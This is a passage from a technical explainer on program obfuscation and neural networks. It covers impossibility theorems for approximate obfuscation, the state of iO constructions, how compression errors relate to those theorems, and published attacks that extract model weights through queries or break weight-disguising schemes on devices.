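Volkovich used this to construct a short certificate that φ is unsatisfiable, consisting of two strings of coin tosses, r and r′, for which O(φ; r) = O(ψ; r′). Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a certificate, so NP would be contained in coNP, which complexity theorists consider very unlikely. The argument works even if the distance between obfuscations of equivalent formulas is 99%, since any overlap provides a certificate.

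Statistically secure obfuscation of 3-CNF formulas is possible with fixed errors. A method that Leslie Valiant published in 1984 starts from the list of all three-variable clauses, which has 1,293,600 entries for 100 variables. The obfuscator tries random inputs and, whenever the original formula accepts one, crosses out every clause that the input violates. It then publishes the AND of the remaining clauses. With enough random inputs, the new formula is wrong on only a small share of inputs. Its distribution depends only on the function the original formula computes, so equivalent formulas have identically distributed obfuscations. An unsatisfiable formula and one with a single satisfying input will almost always both produce a formula that rejects everything, so the certificate does not distinguish them.

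Brakerski, Brzuska and Fleischhacker (2016), in *On Statistically Secure Obfuscation with Approximate Correctness*, ruled out approximate copies for general circuits by hiding the satisfying input among the outputs of a PRF. For a formula Ψ that has at most one satisfying input, a PRF key k and a random string s, their circuit computes

X(x) = PRF(k, x) XOR 1 if Ψ(x XOR s) = 1, and PRF(k, x) otherwise.

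If Ψ is unsatisfiable, X is equivalent to the plain PRF, and statistical security makes the obfuscations of the two almost identically distributed. If one input w satisfies Ψ, then X differs from the PRF only at x₀ = w XOR s. An obfuscator that may be wrong on 10% of inputs has room to ignore that difference, so the proof has to show that it usually does not:

1. Replace the key k with a punctured key, which works everywhere except at x₀, and store the output bit for x₀ separately. The new circuit is equivalent to the old one, so its obfuscation has almost the same distribution.
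2. If the stored bit is the PRF's real output, the circuit is equivalent to the plain PRF. Its obfuscation contains almost no information about the random point x₀, so it is wrong there with probability at most about 10%.
3. To an efficient algorithm with the punctured key, the real bit and the flipped bit look equally random. The obfuscator must therefore reproduce the flipped bit with probability about 90% as well.

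The obfuscated X thus gives the flipped bit at x₀ about 90% of the time, while the obfuscated PRF gives it at most about 10% of the time. The distance between the two obfuscations is at least about 80%, or 1 − 2ε for an average error of ε. This distance is large when the formula is satisfiable and negligible when it is not. Telling large distances from small ones is a problem in both AM and coAM. AM contains the problems for which a prover can convince a verifier of a "yes" answer by responding to the verifier's random bits, and coAM is its counterpart for "no" answers. Since satisfiability remains hard for formulas with at most one satisfying input, statistically secure approximate iO cannot exist if one-way functions exist and NP is not contained in both AM and coAM. This holds for any average error noticeably below one half.

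Brakerski and colleagues asked this question because approximate copies would be enough to turn one-way functions into public-key encryption, and whether that can be done at all is a major open question. Even obfuscations that are only correlated, with a distance well above zero, could serve this purpose. For an average error of 10%, their theorem rules out distances up to about 27%. A distance of 80% is trivial to achieve for functions with one output bit, because the obfuscator can publish the original circuit with probability 80% and otherwise publish a program that always returns the same random bit. Distances in a small part of the range between 27% and 80% would still give public-key encryption, and the theorem does not rule them out.

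Volkovich's second theorem does not assume that one-way functions exist, but it does assume a stronger obfuscator, one whose output program is correct on all inputs at once with probability at least 1 − ε. Neither result implies the other.

| Result | What the copy must get right | Extra assumption | Distance ruled out | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkovich, first theorem | Every input, always | None | Anything below 1 | NP ⊆ coNP |
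| Volkovich, second theorem | Every input, with probability 1 − ε | None | Below (1 − 2ε)² | NP ⊆ coAM |
| Brakerski and colleagues | A share 1 − ε of inputs on average | One-way functions | Up to just under 1/3 − 2ε/3 | NP ⊆ AM ∩ coAM |

### Where iO stands in 2026

The first candidate for general iO appeared in 2013 and relied on an algebraic tool called multilinear maps. Attackers repeatedly broke early versions of these maps. In 2020, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai gave a construction, published as *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*. It assumes the subexponential hardness of four problems that cryptographers had studied for other purposes. Two involve different kinds of noisy linear equations, one involves a very simple pseudorandom generator, and one involves elliptic curves with a special product operation.

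A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve assumption, so *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) describes the construction as not post-quantum secure. The paper proposes a lattice-based alternative that relies on a new variant of LWE. According to Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), all current lattice-based candidates for iO depend on new, non-standard assumptions, many of which attackers have broken. Their paper, *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, shows that under LWE, the problem of building iO reduces to obfuscating PRFs alone.

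Other work tries to get more from weaker iO. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) obfuscate Turing machines with inputs of any length, provided that a certain formal theory can prove the machines equivalent. Their construction needs only polynomially secure iO and other standard assumptions, whereas earlier ones needed subexponentially secure iO.

None of these constructions is close to practical use. The reference page *Indistinguishability Obfuscation (IO/iO)* cites a 2017 measurement in which the obfuscated AND of 32 input bits was nearly a dozen gigabytes. A complete table of that function's outputs takes about half a gigabyte and hides the code perfectly, so obfuscation is useful only for longer inputs. For 64 input bits, the table would need more than two billion gigabytes.

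*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removes one computationally heavy step, the conversion of functional encryption into iO, but decryption still requires a lot of computation. PSE, a cryptography research group at the Ethereum Foundation, is developing this approach further. Its 2026 roadmap, *Machina iO*, still listed obfuscation for 64 or more input bits as a goal and described the project as 10% complete. PSE planned to present either a working program of about that input size or an estimate of the hardware it would require.

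## Do the errors of compressed neural networks match the errors the theorems cover?

Developers routinely compress neural networks, and a compressed network answers some inputs differently from the original. It is an approximate copy, but the theorems cover only certain kinds of errors on certain inputs.

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit many examples. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Nobody can list the right output for every input, and the network gets many inputs wrong even before it is changed. Users therefore accept a changed network if it does about as well as the original on average, usually on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions).

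Published claims that a compressed model is as good as its original rest on a loose standard. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) examined 16 such claims. None specified in advance how large a difference would still count as negligible, and ten gave no number at all.

### Four ways to change a network

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) simulates a simple form of it, which spaces levels evenly across the range of a group of neighbouring weights and rounds each weight to the nearest level. With 4 bits there are 16 levels. If the weights in a group run from −0.75 to 0.75, the levels are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.35.

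Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole layers. Distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Developers can also add small random numbers, called noise, to the weights or the outputs.

Simple rounding is deterministic, so if a quantised network answers an input differently from the original, it does so every time. Its errors are therefore fixed, as are those of pruned and distilled networks. Some quantisation methods have a random element because they use a sample of text to decide how to round. Singh found that changing only this sample could reverse which of two 4-bit methods scored higher in five of eight comparisons. But a bound on random errors would require the chance of an error, over the choice of sample, to be small for every input, and nobody guarantees that.

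Fresh noise causes random errors, but they are common on inputs where the two highest-scoring answers are nearly tied. Suppose the noise changes the gap between those answers' scores by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the noise reverses their order is about 1 in 30,000 if the gap is 4, but 46% if the gap is 0.1. A bound on random errors has to hold for the worst input, so a single near-tie raises the worst-case error rate to almost one half.

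Some models decline to answer when their confidence is low. In one of Khan and T's tests, a small model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 62.3% when it answered only the half of the questions on which its confidence was highest. Bitansky and Paneth require every answer the copy gives to match the original's, so this does not count as refusal under their definition. A program that ran both the original and a compressed copy, and answered only when they agreed, would meet the definition, but it would save nothing because it would contain the original.

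### How often the answers change

Khan and T gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to 8-bit and coarser copies of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The 8-bit copies scored 49.5% and 67.5%, respectively.

| Bits per weight | Qwen3-0.6B: answers changed | Qwen3-0.6B: score | Qwen3-1.7B: answers changed | Qwen3-1.7B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.8% | 49.8% | 9.8% | 67.6% |
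| 5 | 32.4% | 47.3% | 18.5% | 65.1% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 39.6% | 27.8% | 60.8% |
| 3 | 74.3% | 24.6% | Not tested | Not tested |

Even the 8-bit copy of the smaller model differed from the 16-bit original on 5.0% of the questions. At 3 bits, the score was about the same as random guessing. Khan and T also made five noisy copies of the smaller model, with weight errors as large on average as those of one rounded 4-bit version. The noisy copies changed 45% to 68% of the answers, and the rounded version changed 51%.

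Compression loses less with larger models and better methods. Singh collected published results for quantised versions of Llama-3.1, a family of models with 8 to 405 billion weights. In the median comparison, 4.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. This figure leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, so the total share of changed answers may be higher.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, looked at single tokens instead of answers to questions. She compared 802 quantised, pruned or noisy copies of 19 models with their originals, giving both versions the same preceding text. With ordinary settings, the copies kept most of the original's top choices, but rounding to 2 bits changed 94% to 100% of them. She did not test distillation.

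A copy can match the original on far more than half of single tokens but on far fewer than half of whole answers. If it changes 1% of tokens, independently of one another, only about 5% of its 300-token answers will be identical to the original's.

### Equal scores and equal answers

In Khan and T's test, the 6-bit copy of the smaller model scored slightly higher than the 8-bit copy, although it changed almost one answer in six. It lost nearly as many correct answers as it gained.

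*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) introduced a count of such changes, called flips, because accuracy alone hides them. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, separate the number of flips from their direction. If v of N results change between right and wrong, and a share f of these changes are improvements, then

new score = old score + v · (2f − 1)/N.

If the results on 100 of 1,000 questions change, the score stays the same when 50 of the changes are improvements and rises by two percentage points when 60 are.

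Singh found 145 comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same score as its original. In 128 of them, the two models still got different questions right. The most extreme case was a test of 198 questions on which the compressed model lost 34 right answers and gained 34 others.

Accuracy scores put some limit on how much two models can disagree. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that if two models both have accuracy a, the share of questions that both get right can be anything from max(0, 2a − 1) to a. For two models that score 60%, that range is 20% to 60%. If both score above 75%, they must both be right on more than half of the questions, and so give the same answers there. If both score below 50%, they may have no right answers in common.

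Compressed models that agree with the original equally often can also have different benchmark scores. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy, and the other gained 4.8. The theorems concern agreement with the original, so benchmark scores can't be compared with their limits.

### Outputs that shift while the answer stays the same

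The theorems compare strings of bits, which are either equal or not. A network's raw outputs are real numbers, and quantisation shifts nearly all of them. If the original network gives a token a probability of 0.6137 and the quantised copy gives it 0.6134, a strict comparison counts an error. By that standard, the copy could be wrong on every input and still give the same answers as the original.

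Rounding the outputs before comparing them solves this problem. The usual way is to keep only the top choice. Felicio proves how much the probabilities must move before that choice can change. Let δ be the gap between the original's two highest probabilities, and let TV (total variation) be half the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. The top choice can change only if

TV ≥ δ/2.

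For another token to overtake the top token, the top token's loss in probability and the other token's gain must add up to at least the gap between them, and neither can be larger than TV. Suppose the original gives three tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, and the copy gives them 55%, 34% and 11%. The gap in the original is 30 points, so the top token stays the same as long as TV is below 15 points, and here TV is 5 points.

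Over many inputs, the share of changed top choices is at most F(h) + 2·TV/h for any h > 0, where F(h) is the share of inputs with a gap below h and TV is now the average over those inputs. If 10% of inputs have a gap below 20 points and the average TV is 1 point, at most 20% of top choices change. Real copies change far fewer top choices than this bound allows. In Felicio's measurements, the median ratio of the share of changed choices to TV was 1.05, which suggests that about 1% would change in this example.

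Rounding every probability to two decimals works less well, because some values always lie close to a rounding boundary. A shift of 0.0005 moves about 5% of evenly spread values across a boundary. With a thousand outputs, about 50 would change, so the complete rounded output would almost never match. A network meant to output bits does not have this problem if its values stay far from the threshold. For example, if it outputs about 0.1 for 0 and 0.9 for 1, with a threshold of 0.5, a shift of 0.3 changes no bits.

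Tiny numerical differences also arise when the same network runs twice on the same input. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again gives 100. But if 0.4 + 0.4 is added first, the sum is 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. On a server, the order can depend on how many other requests it is processing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one model on the same input produced 80 different texts, although the model always picked the most probable token.

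*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that such differences almost disappear with 32-bit arithmetic but are substantial with BF16, a common 16-bit format. Comparing a copy with the original therefore requires fixing the hardware, the number format and the way the server groups requests. If the model picks tokens at random, the random seed must also be part of the input. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched between two honest runs of the same model with a shared seed.

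### Random bits and natural text

Canetti and colleagues state the theorem on fixed errors in terms of agreement on random bit strings, drawn uniformly from the function's whole domain. Developers, however, test networks on exam questions, articles or photographs, which make up a tiny share of all bit strings.

In ASCII, the standard encoding of English text, every byte begins with a 0. Only one in 2^100 strings of 100 bytes has this form, and far fewer are meaningful. Two programs can therefore agree on every ASCII text and almost never agree on random strings. A copy can also be wrong on every text of that length and right on all but one in 2^100 random strings, so neither rate of agreement limits the other. The same is true of images. Random pixels look like static, and a test on photographs doesn't measure what a network does with static.

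Even results from one kind of natural text may not carry over to another. Kullback–Leibler divergence is a common measure of how much two models' next-token probabilities differ. Felicio found that at the same divergence, copies of the same model changed 1.6 to 2.6 times as many top choices on some texts as on others. They changed the fewest on school mathematics problems.

The impossibility theorem can be adapted to some distributions of text. The adaptation uses an efficient encoding that turns every bit string into a different text and that anyone can efficiently reverse. A new function decodes a text into bits and applies a robust unobfuscatable function to them. If a copy of the new function is right on 51% of encoded random strings, then a program that runs the encoder and then the copy is right on 51% of random bit strings, and the extractor can recover the key from that program. For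 example, each byte could select one of 256 words, but the resulting texts would be random lists of words. To cover the articles and questions that people give to a model, the encoding would have to turn random bits into texts with the same distribution.

### Which theorem fits which change

The theorems concern functions designed to leak a key, so they apply to a compressed network only if the original network computes such a function. Bitansky and Paneth's theorem on fixed errors is the relevant one for quantised and pruned versions of such a network. Most of the agreement figures above would be high enough to meet that theorem's requirement if they held on random bit strings.

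Distillation is unlikely to produce such a copy. If an efficient training method could reach 51% agreement with a robust unobfuscatable function using only its outputs, anyone with oracle access could train a copy and run the extractor on it to recover the key. But oracle access to such a function does not reveal its key. If a network can learn a function from outputs alone, a distilled copy reveals nothing that queries would not.

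With noise, the theorem of Barak and colleagues usually doesn't apply, because it needs errors to be extremely rare on every input and noise can easily change the output on near-ties. It could still apply to a network whose outputs stay far from the point where they would change. If it took a shift of six standard deviations to change any output, the chance of an error on each input would be about one in a billion, which is low enough for their extractor to succeed in most runs of a million gate queries. In other cases, the theorem on fixed errors can apply, because it only needs the average error to be below one half.

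| Change to the network | Errors | Closest theorem | Condition on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation or pruning | Fixed | Bitansky and Paneth, from trapdoor permutations | Its rounded outputs are right on more than half of random bit strings |
| Distillation | Fixed | The same | The same, which training on outputs alone cannot achieve for these functions |
| Noise, with near-ties | Random, but frequent on some inputs | The same | Its average error on random bit strings is noticeably below one half |
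| Noise, with wide gaps everywhere | Random and very rare | Barak and colleagues, from one-way functions | Errors are very rare on every input |
| Declining to answer | Refusals, usually mixed with wrong answers | Bitansky and Paneth, from one-way functions | Every answer it gives matches the original's |

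## Can neural networks be obfuscated because they need only be approximately right?

No method can protect every neural network with VBB security, even if the obfuscated networks may be wrong on almost half of their inputs. This follows from Bitansky and Paneth's theorem, because neural networks can compute the functions whose keys leak even from copies this inaccurate. The theorem does not settle whether the networks that developers train in practice can be protected, and most of the evidence about those comes from attacks.

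### Networks can compute every circuit

A common building block of neural networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). It computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and outputs 0 if the result is negative. In symbols, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When the inputs x and y are bits, these units can act as logic gates:

- NOT x = 1 − x
- x AND y = ReLU(x + y − 1)
- x OR y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

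If x and y are both 1, the AND unit outputs ReLU(1) = 1. Otherwise x + y − 1 is 0 or −1, and the unit outputs 0. A network can therefore compute any circuit using one unit for each AND or OR gate, plus units that carry bits unchanged from one layer to the next.

A network also accepts inputs that are not bits, such as 0.5, and its outputs on these could give away secrets that the circuit hides. An additional first layer prevents this by rounding the inputs. If every input is a multiple of 1/256, the expression

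ReLU(256x − 127) − ReLU(256x − 128)

equals 0 for every x below 1/2 and 1 for every other x. Someone who queries the network then learns only what the circuit outputs on bits.

Suppose now that an approximate VBB obfuscator for all networks existed. It would also provide one for all circuits:

1. Write the circuit P as a network with a rounding layer.
2. Apply the network obfuscator.
3. Write the resulting network as a circuit, which is possible because computers do their arithmetic with logic gates, and round its outputs to bits.

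The final circuit agrees with P on as many random bit strings as the obfuscated network does with the original network. It is also just as secure, because an attacker who holds the obfuscated network could carry out the third step herself, and a simulator can answer any query to the original network by querying P. But if trapdoor permutations exist, no such obfuscator for circuits is possible at any agreement noticeably above one half.

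Limiting the number of layers does not avoid the problem, at least for exact copies. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least t of its inputs are 1. Two units can compute it as ReLU(z − t + 1) − ReLU(z − t), where z is the sum of the inputs. Barak and colleagues proved that, if factoring certain large numbers is hard, a fixed number of layers of such gates can compute their unobfuscatable functions, however long the keys are. They use a PRF by Moni Naor and Omer Reingold that needs a fixed number of layers. The D part of the unobfuscatable functions does little more than encrypt, decrypt and evaluate a PRF, so it needs few layers too. The long computation happens outside the network, when the extractor runs the C part gate by gate.

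Barak and colleagues add that a class of programs too simple to contain their unobfuscatable functions would also exclude many algorithms that cryptographers need. Someone who only wants to protect an image classifier does not need those algorithms. But standard network designs are complex enough to contain the unobfuscatable functions, so a method for obfuscating every network of a standard design would still have to handle them.

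The theorem about shallow networks does not cover fixed errors. Bitansky and Paneth's functions output a zero-knowledge proof with every value, so a shallow version would also have to produce these proofs in a fixed number of layers. No published result appears to settle whether that is possible.

### Adding a leak to a useful network

The networks in this argument do nothing useful, but a small addition can make a useful network leak as well. Barak and colleagues designed a digital signature program that outputs, along with each signature, the value of an unobfuscatable function and the signing key masked with that function's secret. Someone who can only request signatures learns nothing that helps forge one, but anyone who has the code of an exact copy can recover the function's secret and unmask the signing key.

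The same construction works for a trained network N, even with fixed errors. Add two outputs to N:

- the value of the robust unobfuscatable PRF that Yang and colleagues constructed, with a secret s;
- the weights of N, encrypted with s as the key.

A user with only oracle access gets N's answers, some strings that look random, and a ciphertext she cannot decrypt. If she has the code of a copy that is right on noticeably more than five sixths of random inputs, she can extract s, take the most common ciphertext, and decrypt the weights. So for every trained network there is a larger one that gives the same answers, but whose weights no obfuscator can hide while keeping this level of accuracy.

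An owner could avoid this leak by having the obfuscator preserve only N's answers. The obfuscator could then delete the additional outputs, which no user of the network needs. A general method has no information about which outputs the owner needs, so it has to treat them all as equally important.

### When the secret affects only some inputs

If the leaking function affects only a small share of the inputs, an obfuscator may be able to delete it without any instructions from the owner. Suppose a network computes a robust unobfuscatable function on a share m of its inputs, for instance those that begin with a certain string, and performs an ordinary task on the rest. An obfuscator with a total fixed error of e can put all its errors on the first group. The error rate within that group can then be as high as e/m. The theorem of Bitansky and Paneth guarantees a leak only if

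e/m < 1/2, that is, e < m/2.

With m = 1%, the limit is a total error of 0.5%.

| Total error | Highest possible error within the 1% | Must the key leak? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 40% | Yes, because at least 60% of the function's outputs are right |
| 0.6% | 60% | Not necessarily, because as few as 40% may be right |
| 1% | 100% | No, because the obfuscator can replace the whole function with zeros |

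At 0.6%, the copy may still leak the key, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will. At 1%, the obfuscator can remove every trace of the planted key without affecting the ordinary task. But it must still hide how the network performs that task, and the calculation doesn't show how.

This way of avoiding the leak doesn't work if the errors are random and every input has at most a 1% chance of one. That limit also applies to the inputs on which the network computes the leaking function, so the key leaks however small m is.

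The errors of compressed networks are fixed and often affect several percent of answers. With a total error of 5%, a leak is certain only if the function occupies more than 10% of the inputs. This share also depends on the distribution of inputs, so a function that a network computes on 10% of random bit strings may never be used on photographs. Tolerance for errors therefore removes the obstacle that the theorems describe for networks that do ordinary work and contain a small planted secret.

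### A general method or a method for one kind of model?

Barak and colleagues call the idea of a general-purpose virtual black box (VBB) "inherently flawed", but they also ask whether obfuscation might be possible for a restricted class that includes some useful programs. Canetti and colleagues point out that several families of interest can already be obfuscated with VBB security, under strong assumptions.

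PSE's blog post *Is Boolean Obfuscation Easy* is more dismissive of the 2001 theorem. It argues that an obfuscated program need not be a perfect black box, and that a better test is whether an attacker can recover any bits of a string hidden in the program. The functions from 2001 fail this test too, because an attacker who has the code can recover their entire key. But the post is right that the theorem provides no way to attack other programs.

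Bitansky and colleagues give the strongest evidence that the problem extends beyond contrived functions. Their impossibility result for VBB obfuscation with side information covers PRFs and, if iO exists, every family of programs with what they call super-polynomial pseudo-entropy. Roughly, this means that on a long enough list of inputs, the outputs seem to contain more randomness than the program's code could hold. Encryption and signature programs that generate their random bits with a PRF also have this property, but there appears to be no published proof of whether families of trained networks do.

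VBB security is also hard to define for one particular model. If the definition has to hold only for a single fixed network, the simulator can have that network's weights built in. It can then match any attacker without making a query, so even the unprotected network counts as securely obfuscated. A meaningful definition has to cover a family of networks, such as all those a company might have obtained by training on its secret data, and require for each attacker one simulator that works for the whole family. Researchers do not seem to have proved or ruled out this kind of security for realistic families of trained networks.

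iO applies to any network that someone has written as a circuit, but its guarantee covers only networks that give identical outputs. For instance, reordering the units in a layer produces an equivalent network. So does doubling all the weights and the constant that go into a ReLU unit and halving the weights that come out of it. Two networks that developers trained separately for the same task will differ on some inputs. Even if they agree on 99.9% of inputs, iO does not promise to hide which of them the owner obfuscated.

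### Copying a network through queries

Obfuscation can only protect what queries do not already reveal, so it adds little protection to a network that someone can reconstruct from its outputs.

Researchers have studied such reconstruction since 1991. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2020, attacks could produce an equivalent network for ReLU networks with one or two hidden layers. In 2020, Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues argued that the task resembles breaking a cipher, with the weights in place of the key, and presented an attack for networks with any number of hidden layers. The attacker needs only the weights of an equivalent network, not the exact original weights.

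How hard a neural network is to copy depends on what it returns. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) notes that raw output scores leak the most information and the label of the most likely class leaks the least. Until recently, nobody had copied a trained network with several hidden layers from labels alone without looking inside it at some stage. Ito, Miura and Todo did this for small image classifiers in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026).

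Their attack relies on the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off. In the space of all inputs, the border between two classes therefore consists of flat pieces, and it bends where a unit switches. The attack proceeds in four steps:

1. It takes two inputs with different labels and searches between them for a point on the border. It then follows the border to a bend and measures the border's direction on both sides.
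2. It repeats this many times and groups the bends that belong to the same unit. Together, these bends show the unit's weights up to a positive or negative factor.
3. It determines the sign of that factor, which shows on which side of the bend the unit is active.
4. It uses the recovered layer to work out the next one.

The third step had been the main obstacle. For each unit, an earlier method started at 100 to 1,000 bends and followed the border from each one, which takes many more queries. Ito and colleagues instead reuse the directions measured in the first step. A unit's weights influence the border's direction only on the side where the unit is active, so the similarity between the weights and the direction varies more from bend to bend on that side. In a test on a network with five hidden layers of 128 units, their method found 506 of 510 signs using 50 bends per unit, while the earlier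 method found 337 from the same bends. Both methods received error-free data about the rest of the network in this test.

The complete attack used smaller networks, with 16 units in each hidden layer. Ito and colleagues trained two of them on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and two on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
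|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.477% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.948% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.000% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.744% |

The networks with four hidden layers have only 13,546 weights and constants, but the attack needed about 390,000 queries for each one. With six hidden layers, it needed about 7.5 million for each. At 1,000 queries per second, copying the smaller networks would take two months and the larger ones more than three years. The attack uses nearly all its queries to collect bends.

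The agreement figures come from 100,000 random noise inputs, so they do not measure how often the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothing. The attack recovered all units except those active on at most 1% of noise inputs. Agreement could be lower on real pictures if some of the missing units are active more often there, which is possible.

The attack also requires favourable conditions. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual assumptions for attacks of this kind: all units are ReLUs, the attacker knows the network's architecture and can submit any real numbers as inputs, and the network computes with high enough precision.

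Liu and colleagues removed the assumption that the architecture is known for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Each unit in a convolutional layer looks at a small patch of the picture, so its recovered weights are zero outside that patch. The size of the nonzero patch reveals the filter's size, and the distances between patches reveal how far the filter moves at each step. Liu and colleagues recovered the architecture of every network they tested, with few additional queries, from both raw scores and labels. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses the same problem for fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all outputs of the previous layer. Amit Daniely and Elad Granot had solved it in 2023 for networks with one hidden layer.

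High precision is harder for an attacker to do without. A ReLU network can compute a PRF, and no efficient attacker can copy a PRF through queries. If such a network begins with the rounding layer described above and accepts only multiples of 1/256, its output stays constant until an input crosses 1/2 and then jumps, so an attacker has no slopes or gradual bends to measure. The attacks succeed on ordinary trained networks because those networks do not hide their structure this way.

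For larger models, copies made with only a few queries are still much less accurate than the original. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 86 million to 1.5 billion weights, which their owners had adapted from public models to particular tasks. An attacker who started from the public model and trained it on 1% of the task's data reached an average accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 91.1% for someone who had the owner's weights. More examples might narrow the gap, but the owner of a model this size still has something to protect.

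### Disguising weights on a customer's device

A model that runs on a customer's phone or laptop is more exposed than one on a server, because the customer can read the device's memory. Many proposals for protecting such models rely on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that even the device's owner cannot read. The impossibility theorems do not apply to these proposals, because the secrets needed to run the model stay in the TEE and the customer therefore never holds the complete program.

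A TEE is too small and slow to run a large model by itself, so in many schemes it disguises the weights and leaves the heavy computation to an ordinary graphics processor. Most of this computation is multiplying a matrix of inputs X by a matrix of weights W. The graphics processor uses the disguised weights W′ to compute X·W′, and the TEE converts the result to X·W.

Adding a completely random matrix R to W would hide the weights well. But the TEE would then have to subtract X·R from the result, and computing X·R takes as much work as computing X·W in the first place. Designers have therefore chosen disguises that are cheaper to undo:

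- changing a small number of weights (a sparse mask);
- adding a product of two thin matrices (a low-rank mask);
- reordering the columns of W;
- multiplying each column by a number.

For a 768-by-768 matrix and a mask made of two-column matrices, the TEE needs about 4 multiplications per number in the result, compared with 768 for a fully random mask.

Zhou and colleagues prove that every affordable combination of these disguises has the form

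W′ = (W + S + L) · D · Π,

where S is a sparse mask, L a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π reorders them. They then break this general form. Scaling turns a column (1, 2, 2) into (3, 6, 6), for example, which still points in the same direction. The owner's weights also remain close to those of the public model, so an attacker can identify each column by finding the public column with the most similar direction. A sparse mask hardly changes these directions. The low-rank mask in the example affects at most 2 of 768 dimensions and leaves the others exposed.

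Many schemes change their disguises regularly to stop attackers accumulating information. These changes help the attack by Zhou and colleagues, which compares four disguised versions of the same weights to work out the low-rank masks. Finally, the attacker briefly trains the recovered model on at most 1% of the task's data to correct what remains of the scaling and the sparse mask. The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting copies across ten combinations of model and task.

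| Scheme | Disguise | Accuracy of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling and reordering | 90.3% |
| General form | All four | 90.0% |

All six results are within about one percentage point of the 91.1% achieved by an attacker who has the undisguised weights. An attacker who trained the disguised model further without undoing the disguise got only about 40%. A designer who tested a scheme only against such simple attacks would have considered it secure.

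Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes several columns together and does the same with the rows. Their attack averages 62.2% against it, no better than an attacker without any weights. They do not claim that the scheme is secure in general, because they tested it only against their existing attack, without adapting it to the new disguise. One block of BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million weights, takes 903 milliseconds with the new scheme and 923 with ArrowCloak. The graphics processor computes for only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds, and the rest goes into disguising data, moving it, and undoing the disguise.

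*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) offers a stronger guarantee. It multiplies the weights by random matrices on both sides and gives an information-theoretic proof that the result does not leak information about the original weights, however much computing time an attacker has. For functions such as ReLU, which act on each number separately, Amulet instead embeds the inputs in a larger matrix, shuffles it, and reduces the result to its original form after the computation.

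The whole disguised model can then run outside the TEE, which only has to disguise each input and restore each final result. On models from ResNet-18, an image classifier, to the language model GPT-2, this takes 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as running the unprotected model. Running everything inside the TEE would take eight to nine times as long as Amulet does. Mao and colleagues aim to ensure that an attacker learns nothing beyond what queries reveal, so they do not try to prevent copying through queries. VBB security is based on the same idea, but they use trusted hardware to achieve it. Zhou and colleagues did not include Amulet among the schemes they attacked.

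None of these hardware-based schemes takes advantage of a network's tolerance for errors. The TEE restores the original results except for small rounding differences, so the loss of accuracy is negligible. The schemes therefore don't show whether a less accurate model would be easier to protect.

TaylorMLP, a scheme for releasing language models without revealing their weights, uses approximation. In place of some of the weights, it publishes the coefficients of a Taylor series, which approximates a function by a sum of powers. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* shows that an attacker can still extract the parameters. TaylorMLP's designers had described its security only informally, and the paper proposes precise definitions for testing future schemes.
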